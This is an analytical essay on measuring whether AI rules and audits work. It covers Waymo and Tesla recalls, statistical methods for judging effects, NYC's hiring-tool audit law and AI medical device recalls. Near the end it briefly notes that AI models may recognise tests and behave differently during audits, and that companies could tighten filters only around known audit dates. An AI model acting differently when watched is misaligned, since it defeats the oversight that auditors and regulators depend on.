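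The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

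Without the total, the word "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards could be several times as long. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3.

In Austin, the cameras caught about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November and about 0.6 a week from then until mid-January. But if school holidays took up three of those later weeks, the second rate was nearer 0.9, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in five. There were too few violations to tell whether the fix helped.

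*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. If so, later changes may have solved much of the problem before NHTSA opened its query. However, the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without being cited if the bus has no camera or nobody checks the footage.

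While waiting for evidence on the fix, the district asked Waymo in November to keep its cars off the roads during the hours when buses carry children, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. A temporary restriction would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would have protected children whether or not the fix worked.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it on 13 August 2021 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*). More than two years later, Tesla filed a recall and issued software meant to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into the remedy's effectiveness (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) gives the number of cars that received the update.

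| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Federal investigation opened | 17 October 2025 | 13 August 2021 |
| Recall filed | 10 December 2025 | 12 December 2023 |
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 2,031,220 |
| Updates completed | All by 17 November 2025 | 94% by mid-2024, 99% by mid-2025 |
| Query into the remedy opened | 6 November 2026 | 25 April 2024 |
| Concern about the remedy | Most known incidents came after it | At least 20 crashes in updated cars, and test results |

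Waymo owns all the cars it recalled, so it could update them in 12 days. Tesla's cars belong to its customers, and more than 100,000 still lacked the update in mid-2024. Comparing all Autopilot crashes before and after the recall would therefore have mixed updated cars with cars that lacked the update. Counting crashes only in updated cars avoids this problem, but 20 crashes among nearly two million cars do not show whether the crash rate rose or fell. An analyst would also need to know how far drivers travelled on Autopilot before and after the update.

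Installing the update did not guarantee any change, because part of the remedy required owners to opt in and drivers could easily reverse that part, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. NHTSA also tested the update with the camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings to drivers began, PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports. This test did not show how the system behaves with a clear view of the driver, but a regulator can test for changes in a system's behaviour within days of an update, without waiting for enough crashes to measure the outcome.

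### Separating a rule from other changes

Neither recall came with an estimate of what would have happened without the remedy. Analysts commonly use two methods to make one.

In an *interrupted time series*, the analyst measures a system's outcome repeatedly before a rule takes effect, extends the trend beyond that date, and compares the projection with what happened. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in 60 of every 10,000 conversations in January, and the number falls by 2 a month to 50 in June. A rule takes effect on 1 July. On the old trend, the number would be 40 in November. If it is 28, the estimated effect is a reduction of 12. A plain comparison of June with November would give a reduction of 22, which includes the 10 expected from the old trend.

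*Difference-in-differences* uses a comparison group. If the number falls from 50 to 28 in a country with the rule and from 52 to 42 in a country without it, the changes are −22 and −10, and the estimated effect is the difference, −12. The method assumes that the number would have changed by the same amount in both countries if neither had adopted the rule.

A model update during the study can bias either estimate. Suppose the provider replaced the chatbot's model in September, and the new model alone prevents 8 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. The interrupted time series would include those 8 in its estimate of 12, so the rule itself would have prevented 4. Difference-in-differences would remove the error if both countries received the new model and it worked equally well in each. If only the country with the rule received it, or if it worked better in that country's language, some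 or all of the error would remain.

But the provider may have introduced the new model to comply with the rule. In that case, the 8 replies it prevented are part of the rule's effect, and subtracting them would be a mistake. If the provider also used the new model in the other country, difference-in-differences would subtract the improvement there and might show no effect, even though the rule had worked in both countries. An analyst needs to know why the provider introduced the model, which can't be determined from the outcome data.

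Companies can make such updates easier to study by keeping a random share of users on the old model for a few weeks. Where that is unsafe or impractical, an auditor can run the same test prompts on both models on the same day, as Facchini did with two OpenAI models. This comparison measures the change in the model but not any change in how people use it.

Waymo's recall would be hard to analyze with either method. The fix reached the fleet only about two months after the faulty release, which would have left an analyst with a short baseline. The release with the fix also included other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses, so the analyst could not have separated their effects from the fix's.

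### A law and a website shutdown

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three online forums around the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House passed the bill on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for fake sexual images of real people, shut down after a service provider cut it off. The researchers treated the two events as one intervention because they came so close together.

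The study used a *synthetic control*, a relative of difference-in-differences that compares the affected group with a weighted mix of several groups that closely tracked it before the intervention, rather than with a single group. The affected groups were sections of each forum where people shared or requested fake sexual images, and the comparison groups were the same forum's other pornographic sections. The study covered 48 weeks, 23 of them after the House vote.

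Activity rose instead of falling. One unnamed forum, Website A, had 737 more posts a week in its deepfake section than the synthetic control, and 111 more contributors who were new or returning after at least two months. On Website B, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, while the sections for fakes and celebrities showed no significant change. The request board on 4chan gained about 3,294 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% were requests for fake sexual images of real people.

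To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the intervention had affected each comparison section in turn. The increases on Website A and in Website B's AI section stood out from all the repetitions. The 4chan increase did too, but with only nine comparison sections, the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote.

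Some of the increase probably came from former MrDeepfakes users, but they may not explain all of it. That site had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, far fewer than the weekly increase on Website A alone. But MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end, and its former users may have posted more often elsewhere.

On Website A, activity started to exceed the synthetic control in mid-March, before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or they may have reacted to the UK's Online Safety Act, which set a compliance deadline of 16 March. Moving the start of the analysis to that date barely changed the average increase, but this check cannot show which law users were responding to.

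Improvements in image generators could also have caused the increases, and the method does little to rule this out. A better or cheaper generator would increase the number of fake images without much affecting the forum's ordinary photographs and videos. The fake sections would then diverge from the synthetic control even if Congress had done nothing. The researchers' claim that the intervention caused the increases is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The evidence against a large fall in activity on these forums is better, although it cannot rule out that activity would have grown even faster without the law.

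Fontana and colleagues cite the study as finding that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on these forums. That is accurate, but the data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to start removing images. The study measured the response to the law's passage and to the loss of a major website. The removal requirement could still have a different effect.

That effect may well be small on these forums. As far as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could tell, Website A ignored removal requests, and posts on 4chan usually disappeared within days, probably before a request could succeed. *It Takes a Forum* also found that users knew the law applied to platforms and to people who share the images, so those who only requested the images, promoted them or taught others to make them felt free to continue. Large social networks that respond to regulators may behave differently,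 so an evaluation of the removal duty should include them.

### When an effect builds slowly

Even after a company complies, the effect may take months to reach its full size. A simple way to describe this is

effect(t) = δ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here *t* is the number of months since the rule began to work, δ is the full effect, and τ sets the pace. With τ = 6 months, the effect reaches 63% of δ after six months and 86% after a year. An evaluator who averages the effect over the first T months gets

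average = δ[1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

This is δ[1 − 2 × 0.393], or about 21% of δ, for the first three months, and about 75% of δ for the first 24 months.

Suppose the rule will eventually prevent 20 harmful replies in every 10,000 conversations, and the government will keep it only if it prevents at least 10. An evaluation after three months would find an average of 4.3, so the government would repeal a rule that works. An evaluation after two years would find an average of 15.1, which still underestimates the full effect because it includes the slow start. The average over only the last three of those 24 months would be 19.5.

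Counting from the date a rule is adopted, instead of the date it applies, makes the error worse. If a rule applies a year after adoption and companies do nothing until then, it has no effect in the first year, and its average effect over the first two years after adoption is only 28% of δ.

### When an early effect fades

The opposite error occurs when a rule's effect is strong at first and then wears off, as the effect of Kentucky's bail law did. If the effect starts at δ and shrinks at the same pace, it equals δe^(−t/τ) at time t.

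| What the evaluator measures | Effect that builds | Effect that fades |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the first 3 months | 21% of δ | 79% of δ |
| Average over the first 12 months | 57% of δ | 43% of δ |
| Average over the first 24 months | 75% of δ | 25% of δ |
| Effect at the end of month 24 | 98% of δ | 2% of δ |

An evaluator who stopped after three months would strongly prefer the rule whose effect was about to disappear. Averaging over a longer period reduces this error but can still mislead. After two years, the fading rule's average effect is 25% of δ, even though its current effect is almost zero.

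Website closures may produce this pattern. In 2018, two large sex advertising sites stopped operating within weeks of new US laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found more of these advertisements within months, along with more visits to sites outside US jurisdiction. An audit soon after the closures would have confirmed that the two sites were gone but missed the later growth elsewhere.

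These patterns can produce the same average. If a rule prevents an average of 4.3 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations in its first three months, its effect may be growing toward 20, constant at 4.3, or fading from 5.4 to zero. Monthly figures would help, because the growing effect would rise from about 1.6 in the first month to 6.8 in the third, while the fading one would fall from 5.0 to 3.6. With few conversations to check, random variation could hide even that difference.

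Nobody knows τ when a rule begins, and it may differ between companies, so an evaluator cannot calculate how long to wait before measuring the effect. If τ were known to be six months, for example, the evaluator could wait 14 months, by which time a growing effect would have reached 90% of its full size. A government can instead publish the outcome every month, starting well before adoption, and record every change of model alongside it. It can also set the dates for judging the rule in advance, so that neither supporters nor opponents can choose the date that suits them best.

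## What single and annual audits have achieved

A single audit can do lasting good if it exposes a fault that the company can fix and has reason not to bring back. The best-known example is an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. New York City's annual bias audits of hiring tools have had much weaker results. Most of their weaknesses have little to do with how often the audits take place.

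### Gender Shades and the tests that followed

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an independent audit of face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. They ran each product on photographs of diverse people and compared error rates between groups. The products did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits. The gaps grew when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at gender and skin type together.

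Suppose a product misjudges 1% of lighter-skinned men, 5% of lighter-skinned women, 5% of darker-skinned men and 30% of darker-skinned women, and the four groups are equally large. An auditor who compares only men with women finds error rates of 3% and 17.5%, and one who compares only lighter with darker skin finds the same two rates. Either auditor finds a gap of 14.5 percentage points, half the 29-point gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

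In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second round of tests. They judged each company by whether it had significantly reduced the gaps between these combined groups, and found smaller gaps at companies that had already faced a public audit than at others. *Saving Face* (2020) reports the same pattern on another set of photographs. The gap between lighter men and darker women was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai, whose result resembled those in the original audit. Amazon was not in Gender Shades, but it had since faced its own public audit and then released an updated product.

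Publicity may explain these improvements better than the audit findings do. Any company could read Gender Shades in 2018 and test its own product for the same fault. If knowing about the problem had been enough, companies the paper did not name should have fixed it too. The named companies also had to consider customers and journalists, who could compare their error rates with their competitors', so a confidential report with the same figures might have achieved less.

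The comparison is not conclusive, though. Gender Shades tested only three products, so it cannot show how much the others improved over the same period. Face analysis was probably getting better everywhere. Microsoft and Amazon are also large companies that could afford to collect new training photographs whether or not they had been publicly criticized. To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning the results, researchers would have to publish some companies' results, send other companies theirs privately, and then test all of them again.

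Another limitation is that companies may fix only what outsiders measure. *Saving Face* found that both Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. The paper also questions whether guessing gender more evenly was the most worthwhile improvement. A company could close the gap on the test and still sell the product for purposes that harm the same people.

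Withdrawing a feature can be a more durable response than repairing it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter acknowledged bias in the algorithm that cropped pictures for previews and stopped using it for most of them. A later update to the algorithm could not bring the bias back to previews that no longer used it, whereas an update to a repaired face-analysis product could reintroduce bias. Gender Shades found a fault in such products in 2018, but only further tests showed that companies had reduced it, so even this case for single audits depends on somebody having repeated them.

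### What New York's law requires

New York City adopted Local Law 144 in late 2021, postponed it twice, and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

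The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting candidates, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies as long as it publishes that figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the law is supposed to work by letting job seekers read the audits and avoid unfair employers, and by pushing employers and their suppliers to move to fairer tools to escape bad publicity and federal investigation. Wright and colleagues judge the law by whether automated hiring has become less discriminatory, and conclude that nobody can tell.

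### Few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Emails to the employers turned up two more audits.

| | Employers checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
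|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some use no such tool, and others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit where students could not find it. The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could rent the same screening model, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

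Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That could well be true of most of them, but the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge an employer's answer.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) got similar results from a later, wider search in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits of a tool for a particular job or employer. The reports covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, while an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all of this software makes recommendations that the law would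 cover, so the shortfall is smaller than these percentages suggest, but probably still large.

The law has had some effect on employers who published nothing. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers had also backed away from the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping a tool removes the risk that it is biased, but whether applicants benefit depends on how biased the recruiters who now read the résumés are. The law does not require audits of recruiters.

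### Why the published results look good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. This may be because companies withhold unfavorable audits, rather than because most tools are fair. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

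Employers have a good legal reason to hide bad audit results. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use an audit that shows a low ratio as evidence in court, and losing such a case could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not answer their questions and may have stopped using the tool. Their findings are what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but they do not claim to have proved this.

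Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits in their larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and the results above comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The low ratios in their collection all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an auditor who had compared only men and women would have found none.

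Both collections probably understate how many ratios are low, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and were selected. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the published ratio is 0.90. If another 20 applicants did not give their sex, the selection rate for women could be as low as 45/120 = 0.375 or as high as 65/120 = 0.54. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives a ratio between 0.75 and 1.08, so the true ratio could be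 below 0.8.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants will not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even at 28%, an employer cannot treat a published ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness.

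The rule for scoring tools introduces a different error because it compares groups at the median score, while employers choose their own pass marks. An audit can therefore comply fully with the law and miss bias that affects applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official impact ratio is 1.0, meaning equal rates. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

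Some audits barely examined the tool. The law permits made-up "test data" when an employer has too few real decisions, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one of them, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. An audit of random scores will show nearly equal results for every group, however the real tool behaves.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the supplier HireVue that seem to share some underlying results. Pooling makes sense when each employer has few applicants. But a tool's impact depends partly on the pass mark, which each employer sets, so an employer with a high pass mark can rely on an audit that mostly reflects employers with lower ones.

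### One violation or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not expert in either AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also said that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

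The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

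Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, has an interest in the matter because it conducted the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One bad audit could account for several potential violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies. A potential violation also does not mean that a tool was biased, since an employer could break the rules on posting while using a fair tool.

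Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that published an audit, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The review therefore could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and published no audit, which is the more serious violation and quite possibly the more common one.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and few arrived. The Comptroller's staff found one reason when they phoned the city's information line posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Fixing the phone line would have helped only to a limited extent, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

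Sources disagree on whether the department could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no such power, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had the power but rarely used it. The department could at least have checked public websites, but it did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits, or even record the audits' dates. An employer could therefore let an audit lapse with little risk that the city would notice.

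The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, ask the city's technology office for help, and monitor the annual requirement. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this argument is hard to give much weight because the department had done so little to look for it.

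The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division that can handle data-heavy investigations, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In a speech in the autumn of 2026, Levine made enforcing existing laws a central part of the city's approach to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department will have to divide its attention between hiring audits and other issues, including personalized pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

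### What more frequent audits could have fixed

Some of the law's problems do concern timing. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have let their audits lapse. Others may have stopped using the tool, published an audit the researchers missed, or not yet needed a new one. An audit from December 2023 would still have been valid when the search ended.

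Some of the 2024 audit reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Suppose an auditor analyses decisions made in 2022 and signs the report on 1 July 2023. If the report signed a year later uses the same decisions, the employer can rely on them until the end of June 2025, when the most recent are two and a half years old. A rule that audits must be less than a year old does not prevent this, because it limits the age of the report, not the data. By then, the supplier may also have replaced the language model behind the tool.

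More frequent audits would shorten such delays if the auditors had to use recent decisions, but they would not help with the law's other failures. Suppose, for example, that 100 employers use tools that disadvantage some group. Sixty of them decide that the law does not apply. The other 40 commission audits, of which 20 reveal the problem and 20 fail to detect it because of missing data or the wrong pass mark. Ten of the 20 employers with bad results publish them, and four of those change their tools.

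Auditing every three months instead of every year would cut the average wait between a new fault and the next audit from six months to six weeks. But 60 employers would still have no audit, and an auditor who compares groups at the wrong point in the scores would make the same mistake four times a year. The ten employers that didn't disclose a bad audit would have no new reason to publish their results. Frequent audits could also make coverage worse, because an employer paying for four audits a year has a stronger incentive to decide that its tool is exempt.

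In this example, a law that covered every tool used to rank or score applicants would do much more than requiring more frequent audits. Wright and colleagues recommend such a definition, based on a tool's output rather than on how much weight the employer says it gives that output. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. Without one, an employer takes a legal risk by publishing a poor result but can keep using the tool without breaking this law. A minimum would give the city something to enforce, but it would also give employers a stronger motive to manipulate the measurement or escape the law's scope. It would therefore work only alongside the broader definition.

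Poor record-keeping has made it impossible to learn whether the tools improved from one year to the next. Several employers or auditors erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. There is no public archive of the reports, which the City of New York (2025) lists among the law's limitations. The reports also lacked version numbers or other information that would show whether a tool had changed substantially. If a tool's ratio for Black applicants rises from 0.78 to 0.86, readers cannot tell whether the supplier improved the model, the employer lowered the pass mark, or a different mix of people applied.

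Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive, leave the old ones in place, and state the tool's version and the dates of the data. These requirements would cost little compared with the audit. A reader could then see whether the version had changed and whether the second audit included any new decisions, although this would not settle which explanation was right.

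## How long an audit result stays valid

A bias audit in New York City is valid for one year, whether the supplier changes its hiring tool every week or never. Engineers have long faced a similar problem with standby generators and stored missiles, which can fail without anyone noticing until the next check. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the engineering book *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, sets out the mathematics of how often to check such equipment, which also gives a rough answer for how often to repeat an audit.

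### Time spent in undetected violation

Suppose a hiring tool complies with a rule on the day of an audit, and violations then begin at random at an average rate of λ a year. Each violation lasts until an auditor finds it, so the probability that the tool still complies t years after the audit is e^(−λt). If λ is 1, the probability falls to 90% after 38 days and to 50% after about eight months. If λ is 0.1, it falls to 90% after just over a year.

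Now suppose that an auditor returns every T years, finds any violation, and has the employer fix it at once. The average of e^(−λt) between two audits is the share of time in which the tool complies. The rest is undetected violation:

share of time in violation = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

At λ = 1, the share of time in violation is about 37% with annual audits, 12% with quarterly audits and 4% with monthly audits. When λT is small, this share is close to λT/2, so halving the audit interval T roughly halves the time in violation.

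These figures assume that the auditor never misses a violation. If each audit had only a 50% chance of finding one, the tool would be in violation 61% of the time with annual audits and 28% with quarterly ones. Frequent, mediocre audits would do better here than perfect annual ones, but only if later audits could find what earlier ones missed. New York's median-score comparison would miss bias that appears only at a higher pass mark, however often the audit was repeated. Recent AI models also often identify situations as likely tests, so they could behave differently during an audit than in use.

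### Weighing the cost of audits

More audits always reduce the time in violation in this model, so the best interval depends on cost. Let c be the cost of one audit and h the harm from a full year in violation, both in dollars. The average yearly cost is

c/T + h × (share of time in violation)

If λT is small, this is roughly c/T + hλT/2. The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises, and their sum is lowest when

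T ≈ √(2c/(hλ))

The exact value of T solves 1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = cλ/h. If c is at least h/λ, an audit costs at least as much as the harm it could be expected to prevent, and the equation has no solution.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $20,000, a year in violation does $500,000 of harm to applicants, and a violation begins once every two years on average (λ = 0.5). The approximation gives T = √(40,000/250,000) = 0.4 years, or 4.8 months, and the exact answer is 5.2 months.

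| Time between audits | Audits, per year | Harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $240,000 | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 months | $80,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| 6 months | $40,000 | $58,000 | $98,000 |
| 1 year | $20,000 | $107,000 | $127,000 |
| 2 years | $10,000 | $184,000 | $194,000 |

Rough estimates of the inputs are good enough because the total cost changes little near the best interval. The recommended interval depends on the square root of λ, so a fourfold error in λ changes the interval by only a factor of two and raises the total cost by about a quarter.

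The employer pays for the audits, but most of the harm falls on applicants. An employer that expected to bear only a quarter of the harm, through fines or lost business, would prefer to audit about half as often. This is a reason to set a minimum audit frequency by law.

### When a single audit is enough

If violations are rare, one audit may be enough for as long as the system stays in use. Suppose the costs are as before but λ is 0.01, or one violation a century on average. The formula then gives an interval of 2.8 years. If the employer plans to use the tool for three years, a second audit halfway through would cost $20,000 and prevent about $11,000 of expected harm, so the employer should audit the tool only once.

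More generally, if the system will be in use for L years and λL is small, an extra audit at the midpoint prevents harm of about hλL²/4. The extra audit is worth its cost if L is greater than 2√(c/(hλ)), which is about 1.4 times the best interval. In the example, this threshold is four years.

The rarity of violations alone does not justify auditing only once. If a year in violation did $50 million of harm, the best interval between audits would be 3.4 months, even if violations occurred only once a century.

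It is also hard to show that λ is low. Suppose an employer has passed three annual audits. If the true rate were one violation a year, it would pass all three with probability e^(−3), or 5%, so the audits barely rule out a rate that high. To rule out a rate above 0.01 a year with the same confidence, an employer would need about 300 years of clean records. Several hundred employers with similar tools could pool their results, but a single employer would have to argue from how the system works, for instance that it runs an unchanging model on its own servers.

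Observed changes in behaviour do not give λ directly either, because a change counts as a violation only if it takes the system past a limit. Facchini found that a rented model's biases shifted within a year. The same shift could produce many violations in a tool that had barely passed its audit and none in one that had passed easily.

### What device recalls say about the rate

Medical devices offer a partial check on the assumption that λ is constant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices by a route that does not require new tests on patients, and it keeps public records of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to these records. Sixty had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls.

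Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. This figure overstates how early recalls come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one. Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls over time, using a method that accounts for the shorter history of newer devices. Their estimate implies that the rate of first recalls fell from about 3.5% of devices in the first year to 1.6% a year in the next two years and 0.9% a year in the two after that.

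| Share of devices never recalled | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Lee and colleagues | 96.6% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Constant rate that matches the first year | 96.6% | 90.1% | 84.1% |
| Invented mix of faulty and sound devices | 96.5% | 93.4% | 91.3% |

The last row gives one possible explanation for the pattern. It assumes that 4% of devices are faulty and have a recall rate of 1 a year, while the other 96% have a rate of 0.01. Each device's rate is constant, but the average falls because the faulty devices tend to be recalled early. The close match does not prove this explanation, since manufacturers could also have made individual devices safer by fixing them.

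*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a recall rate closer to constant. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled, half of those within 458 days. Its statistical model adjusted for differences between devices and allowed the rate to rise or fall over time. For a typical device with a clinical study and no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall was 0.31% after 30 days and 3.69% after a year, almost exactly in proportion to the time. The one-year estimate is very uncertain (95% credible interval 1.15% to 12.67%). Still, a mix of devices with different recall rates would produce both a roughly constant rate among similar devices and a falling average across different ones.

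According to *Inspection Policies*, if the rate does change with time, the best frequency of audits is proportional to the square root of the rate. The recall rate in the first year was nearly four times the rate in the fourth and fifth, so an auditor following this rule would check devices about twice as often in the first year as in those later years. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that a clearance should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies evidence to confirm it.

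Recalls are an imperfect stand-in for violations, though. A recall's date shows when somebody acted on a fault, which may have been there from the beginning. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by cause. Software design accounted for 68 (42%) and later software changes for only seven (4%), while 37 were still under investigation. Many of these devices were probably faulty when the FDA cleared them. The recall dates may therefore reflect how long missed faults take to surface more than how often a sound system goes wrong. A better first check would help catch those faults, whereas shorter intervals between later checks would only limit how long they last.

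The records also give reason to doubt that a violation ends as soon as an auditor finds it. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 remained unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Some of the recalled devices may already have been repaired, since a recall can stay open until every device has been dealt with. But if a repair took six months, a violation would last about seven and a half months on average with quarterly audits, and monthly audits would shorten that by only one month.

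Problem reports might show which devices need an early audit. Ren and colleagues checked devices for problem reports in the FDA's database and manufacturers' safety notices in Europe. They found that eight of the 16 devices with both had been recalled, compared with 22 of the 826 with neither. Some of the notices may have been part of the recall, which would make them less useful as advance warning than these figures suggest.

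### Behaviour on unwatched days

So far, λ has not depended on what the auditor does. But a company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, perhaps by tightening a filter the week before and loosening it the week after.

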